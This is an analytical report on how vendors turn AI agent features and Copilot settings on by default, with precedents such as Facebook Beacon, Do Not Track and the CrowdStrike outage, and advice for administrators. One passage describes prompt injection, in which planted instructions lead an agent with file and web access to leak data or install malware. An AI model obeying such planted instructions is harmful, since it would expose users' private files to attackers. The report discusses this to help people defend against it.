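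Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can also use Chrome. By August, Chrome asked permission the first time Spark needed to browse on a device, and Spark then asked for confirmation before each task that involved browsing. In May, Google's *Gemini in Chrome* listed auto browse as unavailable on organisation-managed accounts. Google Cloud has announced that administrators can turn auto browse on for eligible Workspace users, which makes it opt-in for those organisations.

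### Edge, Firefox, OpenAI's browser and Apple

Microsoft introduced Copilot Mode in its Edge browser in July 2025 as an opt-in experiment. Cowork, another Microsoft agent, carries out its browser tasks in Edge, according to Collab365's *Copilot Cowork now inherits browser controls* (2026), so checking Edge's AI settings alone is not enough to establish what an agent can do there.

When Mozilla added AI Controls to Firefox in February 2026, the AI features it listed included translation, tab-grouping suggestions and a sidebar chatbot. None of the listed features carried out tasks on websites, so the low opt-out rate described earlier is weak evidence of how people would respond to an agent.

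OpenAI released its Atlas browser for Mac in October 2025. Its agent mode was a preview that paying subscribers could select when they wanted it. The agent could use websites but could not download files or open other programs on the computer.

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, was an early example of a move from opt-in to default-on. People had to turn it on when it launched in October 2024, but from January 2025, with iOS 18.3 and macOS 15.3, Apple enabled it automatically during setup on compatible devices. At that time the features mainly rewrote text, summarised notifications and made images. A poor summary can mislead someone, but these tools had far less freedom to act than an agent that uses websites.

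### Files, sign-ins and unchosen updates

An agent in an operating system or browser may be able to reach years of documents and every account the user is signed in to, while a chatbot on a website has access only to what the user types, uploads or connects. Windows gives an agent its own account to keep its actions separate from the user's, but that separation doesn't extend to websites. Cowork browses under the user's existing sign-ins, so an order it placed with an online shop would come from the customer's own account. Gemini can, with permission, use Chrome's password manager to sign in to other sites.

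This access increases the danger of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads. Microsoft warns that such instructions can lead an agent to leak data or install malicious software. An agent that can open private files and visit websites can send the contents of those files to an attacker, even if it can't change any files.

A reviewer should consider what an agent can read together with what it can do. Giving an agent access to the Documents folder is less risky if the agent can't go online. Confirmation prompts add protection only if users notice odd requests, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

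Operating system and browser updates are harder to refuse than a new app, because people who stop updating Windows or Chrome also give up security fixes. Windows 26H2 reaches eligible PCs as a small package that turns on selected features, many of which earlier monthly updates had already installed. An agent's code may therefore be on a PC long before the agent is enabled, and a reviewer's check of the settings is valid only for the version checked.

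Mozilla designed Firefox's main AI switch to block future AI features as well as existing ones, so a person can refuse once without checking after each update. A vendor of built-in agents could offer the same choice, and a reviewer should ask whether "off" covers agents the vendor hasn't released yet.

### Does opt-in always become opt-out?

A common complaint about such features is that "opt-in" only means "not on yet". The table shows whether this is true of the features above. The dates show when the evidence was current.

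| Feature | If nobody changes a setting | Evidence | Source | Change in default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows agent workspaces | Off | Dec 2025, Apr 2026 | Microsoft | None; access to files became stricter |
| Windows taskbar agents | Off | Apr 2026 | Pureinfotech | None |
| Copilot Cowork, automatic actions | Off | Oct 2026 | Brink | None |
| Windows Settings agent | On, for Copilot+ PCs | Apr 2026 | Microsoft | On from the start |
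| Chrome auto browse | Waits for a request; starting state of its permission unclear | July, Dec 2026 | Google, McNeal | Unclear; more people have access |
| Edge Copilot Mode | Off at launch | July 2025 | Microsoft's launch announcement | Unclear |
| Atlas agent mode | Off until selected | Oct 2025 | OpenAI's launch announcement | Unclear |
| Apple Intelligence | On after setup | Jan 2025 | Apple's release notes | Moved from opt-in to default-on |
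| Firefox AI features | Varies by feature | Feb 2026 | Mozilla's launch announcement | No agent to count |

Of the eight features outside Firefox, Apple's, which was the least like an agent, moved from opt-in to default-on. Three stayed opt-in, one was on from the start, and the record is unclear for the other three. As far as this evidence shows, the vendors withdrew none of them. Microsoft changed Windows Recall, which saves snapshots of the screen, from default-on to opt-in before release.

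"Always" is wrong about what has happened so far, but the complaint is also a prediction, and the table can't refute that. The three features that stayed opt-in have a combined record of only about 15 months, counting each from its introduction to the date its default was last documented. Even if every opt-in feature eventually became default-on, with the same chance of switching each month and an average wait of two years, the probability that none of the three would have switched yet would be a little over one half.

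Other products have gone from preview to default within a year. Claude Code's auto mode took less than five months, and Claude's memory took about ten months for individual subscribers.

Vendors also routinely move interface redesigns from opt-in to default. Microsoft scheduled a new layout for its Copilot app as an opt-in for June 2026 and as the default for July. Similarly, the business features in 26H2 were off unless an administrator enabled them, until the annual update turned them on. People who have watched many such changes have some reason to expect the same of agents, although agents, unlike a new layout, can take actions in a user's name, such as sending email.

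Exposure to these agents can also grow while their defaults stay the same. Chrome's auto browse reached phones and a cheaper plan within a year, without any documented change to its default. Reviewers should therefore track who is eligible and which actions still require confirmation, as well as defaults.

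## Defaults set for whole organisations

Administrators usually decide which AI features employees can use at work, but if they don't choose a setting, the vendor's default applies. In November 2025, GitHub Copilot features that a company's administrators had not configured stayed off. Less than a year later, GitHub began turning such features on.

### How a setting passes from vendor to user

A large GitHub customer has an enterprise account containing several organisations, perhaps one for each subsidiary. Each level can control only the settings that the level above leaves open. GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* defines "unconfigured" differently for enterprises and organisations, and the same distinction is useful for other features.

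| Level | What it decides | What "unconfigured" means there |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The starting value of each policy | Does not apply |
| Enterprise | On, off, or up to each organisation | No administrator has chosen. For a model, nobody has added it to the enterprise's list |
| Organisation | On or off, where the enterprise allows a choice | The enterprise left the matter open and the organisation's owner has not decided |
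| User | Which of the allowed features to use, and how | The user keeps the starting state set higher up |

Some enterprise settings only set a default. GitHub's *Enterprises can default to auto model selection* (2026) describes one that makes Copilot pick the model in each new conversation, though any user can pick another. Other settings restrict what users can choose. GitHub explains that administrators can block the mode that approves every request while still allowing assisted permissions, in which a model approves only requests that are clearly safe.

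Inherited settings are harder to follow when a developer has Copilot through several organisations. For most features, GitHub applies the least restrictive setting, so a developer who has a feature in one organisation has it in all of them. For a few sensitive features, it applies the most restrictive setting instead. Suppose a contractor works for three organisations, and two have disabled a feature while the third has never configured it. If the third gets the feature by default and GitHub counts that as enabled, the contractor can use it in all three, including the two that disabled it.

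### From off to on at GitHub

In November 2025, GitHub (2025) gave administrators a policy for controlling Copilot's agent mode in code editors. All users already had agent mode, so GitHub set the new policy to "enabled" to avoid disrupting their work.

GitHub also fixed a fault that had let some organisations turn on features their enterprise had left unconfigured. After the fix, an unconfigured enterprise policy kept a feature off in every organisation until an enterprise administrator enabled it or let organisations decide. GitHub exempted organisations that had already turned a feature on because of the fault, so two organisations in one enterprise could have different settings under the same unconfigured policy.

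GitHub reversed its default for AI models first. Until the summer of 2026, administrators had to turn on each new model by hand. In late July, GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* announced that unconfigured models would follow one global setting, which was on by default, once they were generally available. For 28 days, administrators could change that setting without affecting anyone. The new rule then rolled out to enterprises between August 26 and September 1, according to GitHub's *Global model policy generally available*.

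Features came next. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) summarises GitHub's notice of September 24, which again allowed 28 days, until October 22. Administrators could choose among three values for a new global default:

- **Enabled** makes current and future eligible features available. This is the value if nobody chooses.
- **Disabled** keeps unconfigured features off, and an administrator must approve each future one.
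- **Let organizations decide** passes the choice to each organisation's owner.

*GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, advice to administrators from the consultancy Convective, quotes GitHub's documentation: "if you don't take action, unconfigured features will be enabled on October 22."

Makhana Mornings' *GitHub Copilot's defaults need a deliberate decision* (2026) describes October 22 as the start of a gradual change and reports that GitHub's documentation still listed the policy as "not currently active" on that date. GitHub also published a post that day announcing that the global default was generally available. Administrators could find out which setting applied only by checking their own company's account.

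### What the global default leaves alone

GitHub keeps any explicit choice to enable or disable a feature or model. Previews also remain opt-in for these customers, whereas GitHub turned on Copilot Memory for individual subscribers during its preview.

Some models stay off regardless of the global default, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and models that GitHub's data retention agreement doesn't cover. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 required data retention when it reached Copilot in November, so business administrators had to turn the model on themselves, according to GitHub (2026). The feature default also excludes a setting that stores developers' local sessions in the cloud.

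These exclusions mostly concern where data goes and who keeps it, and none depends on how much a feature can do on its own. The global default covers the policy for MCP servers, which connect Copilot to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol. Convective calls this policy the setting with the most reach and says it would never leave the choice to a default.

### General availability as the default change

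An administrator who ignores the global default also accepts, in effect, features that don't exist yet. When GitHub makes an eligible feature generally available, the feature is on from the start at every company that left the default alone. GitHub doesn't need to announce a separate default change, and there is no later date when someone would naturally ask whether the feature should be on. Yet GitHub's criteria for general availability don't cover the default.

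"On" here means that developers can use the feature, though it may do nothing until they select it. This is how assisted permissions work, which became generally available four days after the new default began. The default has a greater effect when a feature starts work by itself or changes what an existing agent can access.

Choices made during a preview carry over when the feature becomes generally available. A company that explicitly refuses the preview keeps the finished feature off, while one that ignores the preview gets the feature later. A company that enables the preview for a short trial and forgets to turn it off will also have the finished feature on.

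Whether a company should keep the global default on depends partly on how quickly it reviews new features. Suppose GitHub releases 12 eligible features in a year, and the company takes 30 days to review each one, approving ten and rejecting two. If the default is off, developers wait a total of 300 days for the ten useful features; if it is on, they have the two unwanted features for a total of 60 days. Keeping it on is then better if a day with an unwanted feature does less than five times as much harm as a day with a useful one does good. That may be true of a new display option, but probably not of an agent that can reach customer records. If the default is on and the company never reviews features, the two unwanted ones stay on.

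GitHub itself has doubts about inferred choices. In its August notice, it said it was considering requiring administrators to set the global model policy explicitly and removing the state in which a model follows the default, so that every policy would reflect an intentional choice. Administrators would then choose actively, but they would still be making a single decision about all future models without knowing what those models can do.

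### SharePoint, Salesforce, Zendesk and Microsoft 365

Other vendors have also turned AI features on by default for business customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's auto mode. An administrator's refusal doesn't always last. The three changes below differ in which features they turn on and whether a company can keep them off.

| Feature | Stage | If the administrator does nothing | How to keep it off |
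|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in SharePoint | Preview | Licensed users can create content with it | Set its scope to no sites |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Part of the Winter '27 release | The platform for building agents is on | Turn off the wider Einstein setting |
| Zendesk AI agent tickets | General availability | AI conversations appear as tickets | No longer possible for most customers |

SharePoint is Microsoft's system for storing and sharing a company's files. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft turns on AI content creation in SharePoint by default* reports that Copilot in SharePoint moved from opt-in to opt-out from mid-June 2026, while it was still a preview. People with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence could then ask it to create sites, pages, lists and reports. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, keeps previews opt-in for business customers, so an administrator can't assume that previews have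 the same default setting even within one corporate group.

Administrators can allow Copilot on all sites, no sites, only listed sites, or all except listed sites. A list can hold at most 100 sites, so a company with sensitive files on 300 of its 2,000 sites couldn't exclude all 300. It would have to allow no more than 100 safe sites, turn the feature off everywhere, or protect the sensitive sites in some other way.

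Salesforce sells software for managing customers, and Agentforce is its platform for building AI agents. Semjonova reports in *Salesforce to Auto-Enable Agentforce in Winter ‘27* that Salesforce planned to start turning the platform on in the first week of September for existing customers with access to it. The company had first planned to start in August. It also planned to remove the switch for Agentforce altogether at a later date.

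Removing the switch for Salesforce's agent platform has a limited effect. Administrators can open the tool for building agents only if their company has already enabled Salesforce's Einstein generative AI. Other employees need a specific permission to build agents, and administrators can still deactivate each agent. Salesforce says it will not charge more for the change. But without the switch, a company can turn off the whole platform only by making the broader decision to turn off Einstein.

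Zendesk's customer-service software offers AI agents that talk to a company's customers. In January 2026, Zendesk announced that it would turn on "AI agent tickets", which let staff read those conversations as ordinary support records (Zendesk, 2026). The first customers affected had 33 days' notice, and Zendesk promised them further emails. They could turn the feature off until May 4, when Zendesk planned to turn it on permanently for everyone except customers of its advanced AI agents.

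These tickets make the AI's work easier to check without giving it new power to act, so there is a good case for having them on, although they count towards a customer's storage allowance. More generally, an administrator's opt-out can expire. Zendesk stated the date in its notice, but someone who opted out in February and didn't read that far would have found the feature on again in May.

A default can also depend on the customer's region. In January 2026, Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot for most business customers, but left them off by default in the EU, the European Free Trade Association countries and the UK.

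### A procedure for administrators

An administrator can prepare for such changes without predicting each one. These steps use GitHub's settings as an example, but most apply to other products.

1. **List the unconfigured settings.** Before October 22, GitHub showed administrators a banner with the number of eligible policies they had not configured. A number isn't an inventory, so write down each setting, the level that controls it and its current effect. Then sign in as an ordinary user in each organisation and check what is available, including for people who belong to several.

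2. **Choose the global default deliberately.** Convective recommends "disabled" for companies with no process for reviewing new AI features, because they can still enable features one at a time. "Enabled" is reasonable if somebody reads the vendor's announcements and can act on them within days. Letting organisations decide is not a way to keep features off, because anything an organisation's owner leaves unconfigured follows that organisation's default, which is on unless changed.

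3. **Decide the far-reaching features one by one.** Start with those that connect an agent to outside tools, change shared work or run without a person present. At GitHub, set the MCP policy explicitly even if the global default already gives the right result, since an explicit choice survives a later change of the default.

4. **Check data permissions before enabling the feature.** Find files and sites that all employees can open, and ask their owners whether that is intended. Then use a test account with ordinary permissions to ask the assistant for salaries, customer complaints or plans for redundancies. If it finds something it shouldn't, correct the permissions on the file, because blocking one assistant leaves the file open to everyone by other means.

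5. **Run a pilot with an end date.** Enable the feature in one organisation or for a few sites, and include people who didn't ask for it. Decide in advance what would stop the rollout. At the end, set the feature explicitly to on or off, so that a forgotten trial doesn't decide for the company.

6. **Record the decision and tell people.** Makhana Mornings suggests noting who needs the feature, for what work, which administrator can approve it and who will revisit the choice. The person asking for access and the person granting it are often different. Send the result to organisation owners, and tell developers only after checking the actual account.

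A useful record can be short. For a hypothetical company, it might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | MCP servers in Copilot |
| Decision | Off, except in the payments organisation |
| Reason | The payments team needs to read its fault reports from within Copilot |
| Requested by | Head of payments engineering |
| Approved by | Enterprise administrator |
| Review | March 1, 2027, or sooner if GitHub changes what the setting covers |

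### Missed notices and overshared files

The procedure depends on administrators noticing changes, and vendors don't make that easy. On August 28, GitHub (2026) published a notice about changes to "policies and billing". Among other changes, GitHub announced that, no earlier than September 28, it would put Copilot's cloud agent and its chat on the website and in the phone app under a single policy, on by default. It would also keep chats for the life of the account instead of 28 days. In the German article *Copilot-Umbau*, Cornelißen (2026) remarks that the heading looked harmless for a notice with consequences for data protection.

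Under the combined policy, a company also can no longer allow chat on GitHub's website and in its phone app while refusing the agent, because opting out removes Copilot from both places. Administrators who had made two careful decisions about the old policies might have found that neither fitted the new one.

In the same notice, GitHub changed the default thoroughness of Copilot's code reviews from "Lite" to "Balanced". Organisations whose setting read "Default" would move to Balanced on September 28. Those that wanted to stay on Lite had to select it by name. Administrators are therefore better off treating a setting marked "Default" as unconfigured.

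Turning the global default off can also cause problems when models are retired. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*, GitHub announced in three separate posts that it would remove ten models between November 16 and December 18, 2026. The suggested replacements generally appear automatically if the global default is on, but otherwise an administrator must enable each one before the old model is removed. KBY Technologies points out that the most careful companies are therefore the most likely to leave developers without a working model.

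Even companies with the default on can't rely on it to enable every replacement model. GitHub will retire Claude Fable 5 on December 14 and suggests Claude Fable 5.2 instead. Business administrators have to enable the new model themselves, even though the affected companies had already explicitly allowed Fable 5. Companies that turn the default off need to track retirement dates as well as approvals.

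Old files cause a different problem. Employees share folders with the whole company because it is quicker than listing names, then forget about them or leave the company. A spreadsheet of salaries in one of these folders might stay private for a decade only because nobody knows where it is. An assistant that searches everything a user is allowed to open can find it in seconds.

Collab365 Spaces calls the SharePoint change "an immediate exposure event" for this reason, and advises administrators to allow no sites, or only vetted ones, until they have checked permissions. It gives no example of a leak, and the files were already open to anyone who found them, so "immediate" may be too strong. But the advice has little downside, because an administrator can allow more sites later but can't undo the exposure once employees have read the salaries. Microsoft also offers a control called Restricted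 Content Discovery as a backstop, but it too protects only companies whose administrators find it and turn it on, and Collab365 Spaces says most customers never did.

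## Three earlier default changes: Beacon, Do Not Track and automatic updates

Long before they had AI agents, software companies had to decide which settings to give people who never choose their own. Facebook dropped its default for Beacon within a month, and Microsoft dropped its default for Do Not Track in less than three years. Automatic browser updates became normal practice, although a similar update system for security software later caused a worldwide outage.

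### Facebook Beacon

Before November 2007, a purchase on another website appeared on a person's Facebook page only if that person posted about it. Facebook reversed this for customers of more than 40 companies when it launched Beacon on November 6. According to Chief Justice John Roberts (2013) in *Marek v. Lane*, when someone bought a product or posted a comment on a participating site, the site reported it to Facebook, which published it to all of that person's friends. A pop-up window let the user stop the post but disappeared after about ten seconds. Users could refuse posts one at a time but couldn't turn Beacon off.

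Facebook launched Beacon on by default, without an opt-in preview. Sean Lane, who later sued, said he had bought a ring to surprise his wife, and that Facebook told her and more than 700 of his other friends about the purchase.

*Facebook Retreats on Online Tracking* (Story and Stone, 2007) reports that Facebook called Beacon's critics a marginal minority and expected users to accept it in time. Its executives were confident because of their experience with the News Feed, which shows members what their friends are doing. More than 700,000 people had protested against the News Feed in 2006. Facebook kept it, and users came to like it, according to Chamath Palihapitiya, then a Facebook vice president. But the News Feed had spread what people did on Facebook itself, so its success was poor evidence that users would accept Facebook sharing their purchases on other sites.

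Facebook also had a commercial reason for the default, because advertisers could place ads next to the purchase posts. Citing leaked screenshots, the campaign group MoveOn alleged that Facebook had planned a permanent opt-out and removed it just before launch (Boing Boing, 2007).

MoveOn's petition against Beacon gained more than 50,000 signatures in ten days, equal to about 0.1% of Facebook's 50 million active members. But the number of people who complain is a poor measure of how many object if many don't know what is happening. Charlene Li, an analyst at Forrester Research, found that Facebook had announced her purchase of a table and said she had never seen an opt-out box.

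On November 29, Facebook made Beacon opt-in. According to eWEEK's *Facebook Refreshes Ad System After Privacy Protest*, users had to click "OK" before Facebook published their first story from each participating site, and if they ignored the request, nothing appeared. On December 5, Facebook let users turn Beacon off completely, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologized. He wrote in Facebook's *Announcement* (2007) that the problem with the opt-out design was that Beacon still shared a story if someone forgot to decline.

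Facebook promised not to store the purchases of people who turned Beacon off, "even when partners send them", so partner sites could still send them. Privacy International's *Facebook's Beacon ad programme tracks non-users across the web* reports that Beacon had also transmitted data about people who had never joined Facebook, and who therefore had no Facebook setting to change.

Lane and 18 others sued in August 2008. In a settlement the following year, Facebook agreed to close Beacon and pay $9.5 million. About $3 million was for lawyers, costs and the named plaintiffs, and the rest was for a new privacy foundation with a Facebook executive on its board. The $9.5 million equaled about $2.60 for each of the 3.66 million people the settlement covered, but only the named plaintiffs among them received money.

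In *Lane v. Facebook* (2012), an appeals court upheld the settlement in an opinion by Judge Procter Hug. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented, partly because Facebook could still relaunch the same program under another name, as the plaintiffs' lawyer had conceded. Federal Trade Commission orders later limited how Facebook could change its privacy settings.

The settlement drew 108 opt-outs and four objections. The trial court counted these low numbers in favour of approving it, although the lawsuit was about a company that had treated users' silence as permission.

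Beacon resembles an AI agent that sends messages in a user's name. Facebook fixed the setting within a month, but users' friends had already read what Beacon shared. Yan proposes a short countdown to cancel for an agent's reversible actions. Beacon's pop-up shows the weakness of using one for actions that can't be undone, because a user who looks away for ten seconds loses the chance to refuse.

The comparison with Beacon is weaker for an agent that acts only on request. Lane bought a ring from Overstock without asking Facebook to do anything, whereas a person who gives an agent a task expects it to act. Memory is closer to Beacon because it carries information from one setting into another without the user asking.

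### Do Not Track

Do Not Track is a signal that a browser sends with each request for a web page. A value of 1 means the user doesn't want to be tracked, and 0 means the user allows tracking. If the browser sends no value, the user hasn't expressed a preference. By early 2012 several browsers offered the signal but sent it only if the user turned it on, and websites were free to ignore it.

In late May 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would by default send sites a signal asking them not to track users. In August, Lynch (2012), Microsoft's chief privacy officer, explained that people setting up Windows 8 could accept "Express Settings", which turned the signal on, or choose "Customize" and switch it off. Microsoft also promised Windows 7 users a prominent notice that the signal was on in Internet Explorer 10 (*Do Not Track in the Windows 8 Setup Experience*, 2012).

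Lynch cited Microsoft's own consumer research, which he said showed "strong support" for putting privacy first (Neowin's *IE 10 "Do Not Track" options for Windows 8 explained*). Most people may well have wanted less tracking, but a website receiving the signal needed to know whether that user had asked for it, and a survey of other people couldn't show that.

Under a draft of the Do Not Track standard, only the user should switch the signal on, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Not Backing Down On IE10 ‘Do Not Track’ By Default*. Lynch replied that a standard should allow privacy by default. One reader asked, "Where is my choice here?" in a comment under Microsoft's *Advancing Consumer Trust and Privacy Internet Explorer in Windows 8* (2012).

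The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry coalition, had agreed with the US government to honour the Do Not Track signal, but said the agreement applied only if browsers didn't turn it on by default. In September, Roy Fielding, who co-wrote the standard, added code that made Apache, a widely used web server program, ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. He argued that the signal protects nobody unless the sites receiving it believe a person set it. Apache's developers disabled the code a month later.

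Microsoft stopped turning on Do Not Track by default in April 2015. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, closed its working group in January 2019, citing too little use of the signal and no sign of planned support. Apple removed the option from Safari that year because sites could use the signal to help recognise and track a browser. Firefox removed it in February 2025.

### How far the default was to blame

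In 2012, Help Net Security's *Microsoft confirms IE10 will have “Do Not Track” on by default* reported a fear that the decision might kill the initiative. The default made the signal harder to interpret. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people would have turned it on themselves, and that 95 accept the express settings. A site then receives requests from 95 people and can't tell which 10 would have turned it on themselves, so if it ignores all the requests, it ignores those 10 people's too.

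But this affected only one browser. Websites could recognise Internet Explorer 10, as Fielding's code did, so they could have ignored its signal and honoured the signal from Firefox, Safari and Chrome, where users had to turn it on. Very few advertising companies did so. Google offered the option in Chrome, but its own websites didn't act on it. The industry still didn't adopt the signal after 2015, when Microsoft's default was no longer an obstacle.

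Do Not Track therefore probably failed mainly because compliance was voluntary. Microsoft's default gave advertisers a respectable reason to refuse and may have ended negotiations that could have succeeded, since trust lost in 2012 would not necessarily return by 2015. Sites that earn money from tracking can afford to honour requests from a few users, but the default made compliance expensive by turning a few requests into millions. The signal's successor, Global Privacy Control, was designed to have legal force under privacy laws such as California's.

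The advertisers' objection that a default did not express a user's choice also applied to their own practice of tracking users who sent no signal. Under the standard, a missing signal meant that the user had expressed no preference. Microsoft could have answered the objection by asking everyone during setup whether they wanted to be tracked.

Similar problems arise when an AI agent tells someone else what its user wants. If an agent tells a shop that the customer has approved a purchase, but the approval is only a default setting, the shop can't rely on it. Shops that learn this may also distrust approvals from customers who really did decide.

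In other respects an agent's vendor is in a much stronger position than Microsoft was. Microsoft could send the signal but needed thousands of websites to act on it. A vendor that wants its agent to ask before sending an email can build that default into its own software, and it works without anyone else's cooperation.

### Automatic updates

Automatic updates are the strongest case for turning something on by default. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) reports that 45.2% of internet users weren't running the latest version of their browser in mid-2008. Malicious websites could use known faults in old versions to infect a computer. Updating usually required user action, from one click in Firefox to about ten decisions in Opera, where updating amounted to reinstalling the browser.

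Google took a different approach with Chrome, which it released as a beta in September 2008. Chrome checked for updates every five hours, installed them in the background and began using the new version the next time it started. At first users couldn't turn this off, which made it stricter than an ordinary default.

Duebendorfer of Google and Frei of ETH Zurich measured the results using Google's web server records. They calculated the share of each browser's daily users who had the newest minor version 21 days after its release, then compared the browsers using each one's best recent release.

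| Browser | How it updated | On the newest version | On an older version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Silently, in the background | 97% | 3% |
| Firefox | Downloaded automatically, then one click | 85% | 15% |
| Safari | Through Apple's system updater | 53% | 47% |
| Opera | Manual reinstallation | 24% | 76% |

After three weeks, the share of users on an old version was five times as high for Firefox as for Chrome, and about 25 times as high for Opera. Firefox did slightly better in the first few days, probably because it prompted people to restart while Chrome waited for them to.

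Dark Reading's *Google Chrome Update Scheme Beats Firefox, Safari, Opera* noted possible bias in the study, which was by a Google engineer and favoured a Google product. The study also compared different groups of users. Chrome was only a few months old, and its early users may have been keener on new versions than Opera's.

Within Safari alone, version 3.1.1 reached 53% of users in three weeks, but version 3.2.1, which required a recent version of Apple's operating system, reached only 33%. According to The Register (2009), an earlier study by Frei, Duebendorfer and Bernhard Plattner likewise found that ease of use affected updating far more than perceived threats did. The studies that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled hardly varied in effort, but updating these browsers took anywhere from no decisions to ten, and the share of users who updated differed widely.

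The measurements cover only software versions, so they don't show how many attacks the updates prevented. Still, an attacker can't use a fault that an update has removed, and the gap is so large that silent updates almost certainly protected many people who wouldn't have updated on their own.

Updates also have drawbacks. After their first browser study, the researchers heard from many people who avoided updating. Some said that updates interrupted their work or prompted them at the worst moment, such as during a public presentation. Others complained about having to close the browser, about updates that broke something or about the new design. Users can't always reverse an update without side effects.

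Silent updates avoid the interruptions but let the vendor change what the software does from one day to the next. They also may not take effect until the user restarts the software. Some Chrome users hadn't restarted the browser in three weeks, so they were still running the old version after Chrome had installed the new one. Forcing a restart closes the security gap sooner but may destroy unsaved work. Duebendorfer and Frei recommended gently reminding users to restart.

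### The CrowdStrike failure

Automatic updates can also spread a fault to every machine at once. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, receives frequent updates to the rules it uses to recognise attacks. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers around the world.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch in Falcon. One part of Falcon supplied 20 items for its rules to examine, but the definition of those rules listed 21. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to look for it. A new rule required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read an item that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the rule because it was also designed as if there would be 21 items.

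CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices. Microsoft put this at less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines (TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*). Withdrawing the update didn't repair them, because many were stuck restarting. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online on July 29, ten days after the update. A vendor that can turn off a feature remotely can stop new harm quickly, but repairing the existing damage may take much longer.

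CrowdStrike had not used a staged rollout for these rules. If it had first sent the update to 1% of machines and checked the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, assuming the same share were online. In 2009, Google's servers could already offer a new version of Chrome to only some of the browsers that requested an update. After the failure, CrowdStrike began releasing new rules to larger and larger groups, with a wait between releases, and let customers choose when and where to install them.

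The failure is therefore a better argument for staging automatic updates than for making them opt-in. Staging makes the last group wait longest for protection against a new attack, but a delay of even an hour or two would have revealed this fault.

AI agents have the same weakness, since a faulty update to the classifier that approves their actions could reach every customer at once. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that automatic approval may also help inattentive people, as silent updates do.

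When an agent works well for the first group of users, that is weaker evidence about the next group than it would be for a security update. An update should do the same thing on every machine, and nearly everyone wants the fault fixed. But an agent takes different actions for each person, and people disagree about what it should do without asking. Infected computers also endanger other people, which is part of the case for updating everyone, while someone who keeps approving an agent's actions by hand seldom endangers anyone else.

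### Four features of a good or bad default change

Four features account for most of the difference between these cases.

| | Beacon | Do Not Track in Internet Explorer 10 | Automatic browser updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who benefits?** | Mainly Facebook and advertisers | Users, if websites comply | Users and the vendor |
| **Can the action be undone?** | No, once friends have seen the post | Mostly, by turning the signal off | Often, but not always |
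| **Are others affected?** | Yes, including friends and people who never joined Facebook | Yes, websites may lose income | Yes, mostly for the better |
| **Is the setting supposed to express a choice?** | Yes, since a post looks like a recommendation | Yes | No |

Google gained from automatic updates too, since engineers spend less time supporting old versions. A default change should be judged by whether it also benefits people who never open the settings. Beacon offered them very little, and many users didn't want to endorse a shop just because they had bought something there.

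Reviewers should judge whether users can undo an action separately from whether they can change the setting. After December 2007, the Beacon user could keep all later purchases private, but the earlier posts had already caused harm. An agent's vendor may truthfully say that anyone can turn a feature off at any time, but that doesn't help someone whose agent has already sent the wrong contract to a client.

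A default's effects on other people can count for or against it. Lane's wife couldn't protect her surprise by changing a setting, and a person who receives an agent's email has no say in how the sender configured the agent. But updating one person's browser also protects others, because attackers can use networks of infected computers against people who keep their own software up to date. Duebendorfer and Frei mention one such network of more than 1.9 million computers, which criminals had built in a few months.

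The question of choice differs from the other three because no benefit can turn an untouched setting into evidence that someone made a decision. By contrast, automatic updates sometimes cause harm that is hard to undo, but their benefits can outweigh it. If a memory feature relies on consent, or a shop relies on a customer's approval, the vendor has to ask. Auto mode in Claude Code doesn't have this problem as long as nobody treats the actions it allowed as ones the user approved.

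A single agent mode can include actions that resemble different precedents. Correcting a backed-up file is like installing an automatic update, since most users would want it and can reverse it. Telling a client about the correction is closer to Beacon, so the two actions should have different defaults.

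## How the change is reviewed, and whether it needs a review of its own

Before a default changes, someone at the vendor has to decide that correcting a file and emailing a client need different settings. AI companies already review new models and features, and some laws require reviews. Most of these reviews start when a model or product is new, so a vendor can turn on an existing feature for millions more people without triggering one.

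### What starts a review inside the companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as an AI helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic keeps the policy narrow on purpose and deals with other risks elsewhere. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. Changing a product's settings doesn't trigger a report or a separate analysis. The regular report also covers noteworthy changes to safeguards, so it could include a new default if Anthropic counted permission prompts as protection against a catastrophe, but perhaps not until months after the change.

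Anthropic also ties its routine tests to model releases. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* describes safety, risk and bias evaluations that the company runs before it releases a new model.

For auto mode, Anthropic did more than its scaling policy requires and spent months comparing the new default with the old one. But because such testing is voluntary, a company can skip it next time. The published data cover only Claude Code, although Anthropic later extended the default to most of its Claude apps.

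OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to covering defaults. It applies to a "significant change in the deployment conditions" of an existing model, such as a significant new feature, if the change means the earlier safety reports no longer apply. A new default could fit that description, and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases. However, an agent that sends thousands of emails to the wrong people would fall outside the framework, which concerns only severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

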